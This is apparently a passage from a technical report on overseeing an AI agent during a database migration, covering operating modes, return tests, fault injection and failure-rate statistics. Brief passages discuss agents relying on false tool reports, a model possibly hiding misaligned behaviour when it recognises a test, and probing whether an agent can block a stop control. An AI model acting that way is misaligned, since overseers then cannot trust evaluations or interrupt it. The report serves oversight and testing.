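| Normal | The agent reads and writes, and removes one approved batch per credential | The job passes the return test below | Any condition of the validated envelope fails |
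| Restricted | The agent reads and writes within the limits for the failed condition, with no removals | The checker is slow, down or out of date, the approver is offline, or a person returns control | To Normal if it passes the return test, or to Hold if it meets one of Hold's conditions |
| Hold | A script finishes or undoes the current batch. The agent can then only read, or do nothing if its account has gained extra rights | The reader or writer fails, less than $40 is left, three batches are unchecked, the model, instructions or account rights change, the type of task is unfamiliar, or the log and databases disagree | A named person accepts control |
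| Human control | The agent has no credentials, and the person repairs the data or the tools | The person accepts control | The person returns control to Restricted after recording the cause and any changes, with the databases matching the log |

The return test has four parts, all of which the job must pass:

1. All six conditions of the validated envelope have held for 30 minutes.
2. The checker has found five new test records in a row.
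3. Every batch written in Restricted mode has passed its check.
4. The approver has answered a new request.

The migration should start in Restricted mode and pass the same test before its first removal. The agent stays in Hold until somebody accepts control, so the job still has someone in charge if the approver is asleep when the message arrives. A person cannot return the agent straight to Normal, because the repair may have made the agent's notes out of date.

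### Why returning needs stricter evidence

A single failed condition takes the system out of Normal, but returning requires more than one good reading. Otherwise, a checker that answered in 5.1 seconds, then 4.9, then 5.1 would switch the mode each time. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if it stays in its backup mode until it meets a separate release condition. The 30-minute requirement is one such release condition.

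The more important reason is that a fault is far more likely just after one has appeared. Suppose a test passes 99% of the time when the checker is healthy and 20% of the time when it is faulty. If π is the chance of a fault before testing, the chance of a fault after k independent passes is

P = π × 0.2ᵏ / [π × 0.2ᵏ + (1 − π) × 0.99ᵏ].

| Situation | Chance of a fault before testing | Passes | Chance of a fault afterwards |
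|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running | 0.1% | 1 | 0.02% |
| Just after a failure | 50% | 1 | 17% |
| Just after a failure | 50% | 3 | 0.8% |
| Just after a failure | 50% | 5 | 0.03% |

After a failure, five passes therefore give roughly the same confidence as one pass in ordinary running, but only if the passes are independent. A checker that reads an old copy may pass the same comparison five times for the same reason. To prevent this, each time the return test runs, the software adds a record with a random code to the new database, and the checker has to report that code, which an hour-old copy cannot contain.

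The evidence also has to cover the work done while conditions were bad. Repairing a checker does not correct the batches that went unchecked, and the agent's notes may still contain errors from before the repair.

Both taxi companies had conditions for returning to service. Waymo resumed the day after the power cut, except in limited areas still without electricity. After the Cruise accident, the recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), covered 950 units of the driving software and stated that every affected driverless car would be repaired before returning to service. A software update was appropriate for Cruise because the design had caused the harm, and waiting for the roads to clear would have left the same collision response in place.

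A strict return test could keep the migration in Restricted mode for hours because of a brief network problem. Writing can usually continue during that time, so the main drawback is a delay in clearing old records. If the agent rarely gets back to Normal, the company should repair the unreliable tool or run new trials under the conditions it actually has. Loosening the test to meet a deadline would allow removals again while the evidence was still weak.

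## Testing unusual transitions in advance

To widen the validated envelope, the company has to choose which new conditions to test.

### Choosing which combinations to test

The migration depends on at least ten components: the four tools, the model service, the monitoring model, the approval service, the spending meter, the log and the network. If each can be normal, degraded or absent, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing every combination once would take about 410 days.

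The order of failures also matters, even when the same components end up impaired. If the checker goes stale before the approval service fails, the approver may sign off a removal based on an old report. If the approval service fails first, nobody can sign it off. Ten components can fail one after another in 10! = 3,628,800 orders.

Software testers often settle for covering every combination of settings for each pair of components. Ten components with three settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations, which makes 405 in total. A single test covers 45 of these, one for each pair. A set of tests that covers them all is called a covering array, and it can be very small. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives an array of 45 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of 12 such components. One of the first component's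 three settings must appear in at most 15 of those tests. Keeping only the tests with that setting, and ignoring the first component, leaves at most 15 tests that cover every pair among the other 11, for which 12 tests would be too few.

Pairs are a reasonable place to start because one or two conditions trigger most software failures, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST. But some failures need more. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40% of failures, two parameters together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Testing all pairs could therefore have missed up to 30% of the failures. For the migration, 15 tests can cover at most 1,800 of the 3,240 possible settings of three components. The array of 45 tests would cover them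 all, and Colbourn and colleagues have a 183-test array that covers every setting of four. NIST reports that in several studies, covering combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though it does not guarantee this.

These findings come from ordinary software, which is more consistent from run to run than an agent. Some evidence suggests that agents also do worse when faults are combined. Zheng and colleagues tested only five pairings of different kinds of disturbance at medium severity. Average success was 44.8% when both disturbances were applied together, compared with 62.1% for the harder of the two alone.

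A covering array has another drawback for testing outages. If the three settings appear equally often, about two thirds of the components in each test are degraded or absent, and the run may stop at the first missing component before testing the rest. The company could instead start each test with everything working and introduce at most two faults. This takes 201 tests (one with no faults, 20 with one and 180 with two), which also cover all 405 combinations. Running each double fault in both orders brings the total to 381 tests, which would take less than three days. This is a better main test for the migration, and the company could then use the array of 45 tests to look for problems that need three faults.

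### What a series of successes can show

Suppose the agent fails in each run with probability p. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

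Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If each run is one batch, a migration of 200 batches would have an 87% chance of at least one failure. The runs must also be independent, so the company should reset the agent and the databases between runs. Three hundred batches from one long job share the same notes and context, so an early error can affect many of them.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. If the company ran 15 tests 20 times each without a failure, it could conclude that the average failure rate over those tests was below about 1%. For any one of the tests, 20 successes only limit the failure rate to 14%. If the checker was healthy in all 300 runs, the results provide no limit on the failure rate when the checker is stale.

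A rare state can account for most of the risk. Suppose the checker sometimes goes stale just after a retry damages a batch, and the company has never tested that combination.

| State | Batches out of 10,000 | Chance of a wrong removal | Expected wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trials | 9,950 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Stale checker after a damaging retry | 50 | 1 in 2 | 25 |

The untested state occurs in 0.5% of batches but accounts for 25 of the 26 wrong removals. Halving the failure rate under ordinary conditions would prevent only one wrong removal in every 20,000 batches. Ordinary trials might also miss the problem, because a random sample of 300 batches from real use would have a 46% chance of containing no wrong removals.

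Creating the rare state on purpose is much more efficient. If the company fixed the problem and then ran 59 tests in that state without a failure, it could put an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate there. The expected number of wrong removals from that state would fall from 25 to at most 2.5. This calculation still depends on how often the state occurs, which the company has to estimate from its logs.

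### Injecting a fault step by step

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose during a test to see how the system responds. For an agent, the procedure is as follows:

1. **Run the task without a fault.** He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, injected faults only into tasks that the same agent had already solved. Otherwise, a failure may have nothing to do with the fault.
2. **Choose the fault and what could reveal it.** For example, the writer reports success after copying 600 of 1,000 records, and a count of the new database would show the difference.
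3. **Choose the moment.** Useful moments include halfway through a batch, between an approval and the removal, and just after compaction.
4. **Choose how long it lasts.** It might affect one call, ten minutes or the rest of the run. The tester should also decide whether a retry can succeed.
5. **Restore the starting data and inject the fault.** The log should confirm that the fault took effect, as it did in 1,189 of the 1,191 runs in SSCBench.
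6. **Score what the agent did.** The score should cover the tool calls, the values in them, the state of both databases and the final message.
7. **Repeat the pair of runs.** If b pairs fail only with the fault and c fail only without it, the estimated effect on the failure rate over n pairs is (b − c)/n.

Testers can avoid wasted runs by choosing when a fault occurs. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) made tool calls fail at random, with a medium setting of 17.5%. At that rate, a run of four calls has a 46% chance of having no faults. Random faults are useful for estimating how an agent copes with an unreliable service, but they are a slow way to test one dangerous moment.

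The scoring method can change a test's result. In Gurram's test with one planted error, the wrong-answer rate rose by 22 points when a program checked the calls, the resulting state and the answer. When three language models scored the same pairs of runs by majority vote, the rise was only 2.5 points, which could have been chance. The models had compared each answer with a task description that didn't give the correct result. A company should also check its answer key, because in Gurram's benchmark the stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks.

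Checking the final state is more reliable than judging the agent's message, but it doesn't replace checking the agent's actions. Gupta counted a flight booking as successful if the system held a confirmed reservation for the right passenger. By a similar standard, the migration agent would pass even if it deleted 1,000 good records from the new database and then copied them again, but it would fail a test that also forbade unapproved deletions.

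### Whether the results are valid evidence

Small samples are the simplest problem. Gupta tested each type of fault in 80 runs and concluded that rate limits did the most harm. Agents succeeded in 75 runs with rate limits, 77 with mixed faults and 79 with timeouts alone. Differences of two to four runs could easily be due to chance. Gupta acknowledges that detecting rare failures may require more than 10,000 runs, and that the simulated tasks are less complex than live systems.

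In one fault that He and colleagues studied, an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it as it was. An agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main set of 141 runs, agents relied on the false report 101 times. In 17 of these, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation. In 27 it saw this only after relying on the report, and in 57 it never did. All 101 runs are evidence that a false report can mislead an agent, but only the 17 are evidence that agents ignore a contradiction they have already seen. A larger sample would not remove the need to separate these cases. An agent that never looks needs a mandatory check, while one that looks and carries on needs a block that stops it from continuing.

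The same fault can therefore test different things in different agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation and relied on the false report every time, while GPT-5.6 Luna always saw it first and relied on the report in only one of 29 runs. When He and colleagues removed the tool's cue to read the reservation back, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. If the migration company rewords a tool's messages after its trials, it should repeat the tests that involve that tool.

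He and colleagues also recommend separating prevention, revision and repair. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the evidence too late, it no longer endorsed the false report by the end. This shows revision, but not that anyone repaired the consequences. A migration agent might correctly admit that batch 118 was incomplete, but only after the remover had deleted the originals. The company should record whether the agent avoided the mistake, whether it later noticed, and whether the final data are correct.

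### When the agent recognises a test

A test may also give misleading results because the model can tell that it is being tested. Casper and Mindermann treat this as a practical problem for safety testing and warn that a model might hide harmful capabilities or misaligned behaviour during an evaluation. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether recognising a test changes how agents respond to tool failures. An agent might take more care because it expects to be graded, or less because it assumes that the records are fake.

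The 300 successful runs would then put an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations the agent takes to be tests. The company can make the tests more like real work by using realistic records, the live system's tool names and error messages copied from real outages. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with logs from real work, for example how often it reads a batch back after a timeout. A large difference would be a warning that the test results may not apply to real work, but a small one would not prove that the agent behaves the same way in both when a rare fault occurs.

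Hard limits are easier to test because testers can leave out the model, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. For example, a tester can check that the database blocks unapproved deletions by sending the forbidden command directly with the agent's credentials.

### The Singapore Consensus principles

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, three of which directly concern the operating envelope. The principles describe emerging good practice and are not law.

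**Validated deployment** means setting criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent. The criteria should depend on how autonomous the agent is, what it can do and how sensitive the work is. Developers build the tests, the company using the agent decides how much autonomy to grant, and independent evaluators test the agent in realistic, changing environments. After approving the agent, the company should continue to reassess it during use.

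**Runtime assurance** means making sure the properties tested before release still hold as the agent's memory and surroundings change. Developers should check new information before it enters long-term memory and save checkpoints so an earlier state can be restored. Monitoring must not depend on the agent's own reports.

**Interruptibility** means that people can pause, redirect, stop or reverse the agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot interfere. The controls should range from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. Whoever controls the environment is responsible for undoing the effects where necessary.

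Casper and Mindermann don't specify a maximum failure rate or a number of test runs for these principles, so two companies could both claim to follow them after very different amounts of testing. An outsider with a copy of the system, its logs and a set of the agent's credentials could still check much of what the principles require.

| Requirement | What an outsider could do | What would remain uncertain |
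|---|---|---|
| Release criteria | Compare the dated criteria with the test results | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| Realistic testing | Inject faults that the company did not choose | How often those faults happen in real use |
| Independent monitoring | Insert a false success message and see whether the monitor objects | Whether it would catch other kinds of error |
| Memory that people can restore | Plant a false note, restore a checkpoint and look for the note | Whether the checkpoint contains older errors |
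| A stop control the agent cannot disable | Stop the agent at random moments, and try to block the stop with its credentials | Whether there is a route that nobody tried |
| Reversal of effects | Restore the test databases and compare every record | Effects outside the system, such as e-mails |

Without that access, an outsider could verify very little. Even with it, only the supplier may know whether a model has changed while keeping the same name. The outsider can repeat a fixed set of tests and compare the results. If an update raised the failure rate on those tests from zero to 10%, there would be an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 runs.

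### Admitting and removing a condition

The company can use the cost of failure to decide how much testing a new condition needs. Let r be the share of batches in which the condition will occur, H the cost of a failure and L the highest average loss per batch that the company accepts from it. The failure rate under that condition must be no higher than

p_max = L / (rH),

and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/p_max runs without a failure.

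Suppose the company wants the agent to keep writing in smaller batches when the checker is slow, which happens in 2% of batches. A bad write costs $100 to repair, and the company accepts an average loss of 5 cents per batch. Then p_max is 2.5%, and the company needs 119 runs without a failure. A wrong removal would cost $20,000, so allowing removals would lower p_max to 0.0125% and require about 24,000 runs without a failure. Removals should therefore stay off. If the remover moved records to the 30-day archive instead, a mistake would cost about $100, and 119 runs would be enough for removals too.

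The company should admit the condition only if all of the following hold:

1. Software outside the agent can detect the condition and apply the right permissions.
2. The agent has completed the required number of independent runs under the condition without a harmful failure.
3. The tests include entering and leaving the condition at several points in a batch, and combining it with each single fault that the envelope already allows.
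4. The stop control and the fallback have worked under the condition.

If a run fails, the company should fix the cause before restarting the count. Repeating the tests until a set succeeds would defeat their purpose. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 2.5% would have about a 5% chance of passing one set of 119 runs, but a 40% chance of passing at least one set out of ten.

Removing a condition from the envelope should take less evidence than adding one, as with changes of mode. One harmful failure in use is enough to suspend a condition until somebody finds the cause. A model update, which already puts the agent in Hold, should suspend every condition that depends on the model's behaviour, including ordinary operation. Tests of the database's own limits remain valid unless somebody has changed the database or the permissions.

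The company can then readmit conditions one at a time, starting with ordinary operation and counting only runs by the new model. It should not readmit a condition in which the new model fails, even if the model's average score is higher. If the update improves copying but makes the agent more likely to trust a stale checker, the company can allow writing and keep removals disabled.
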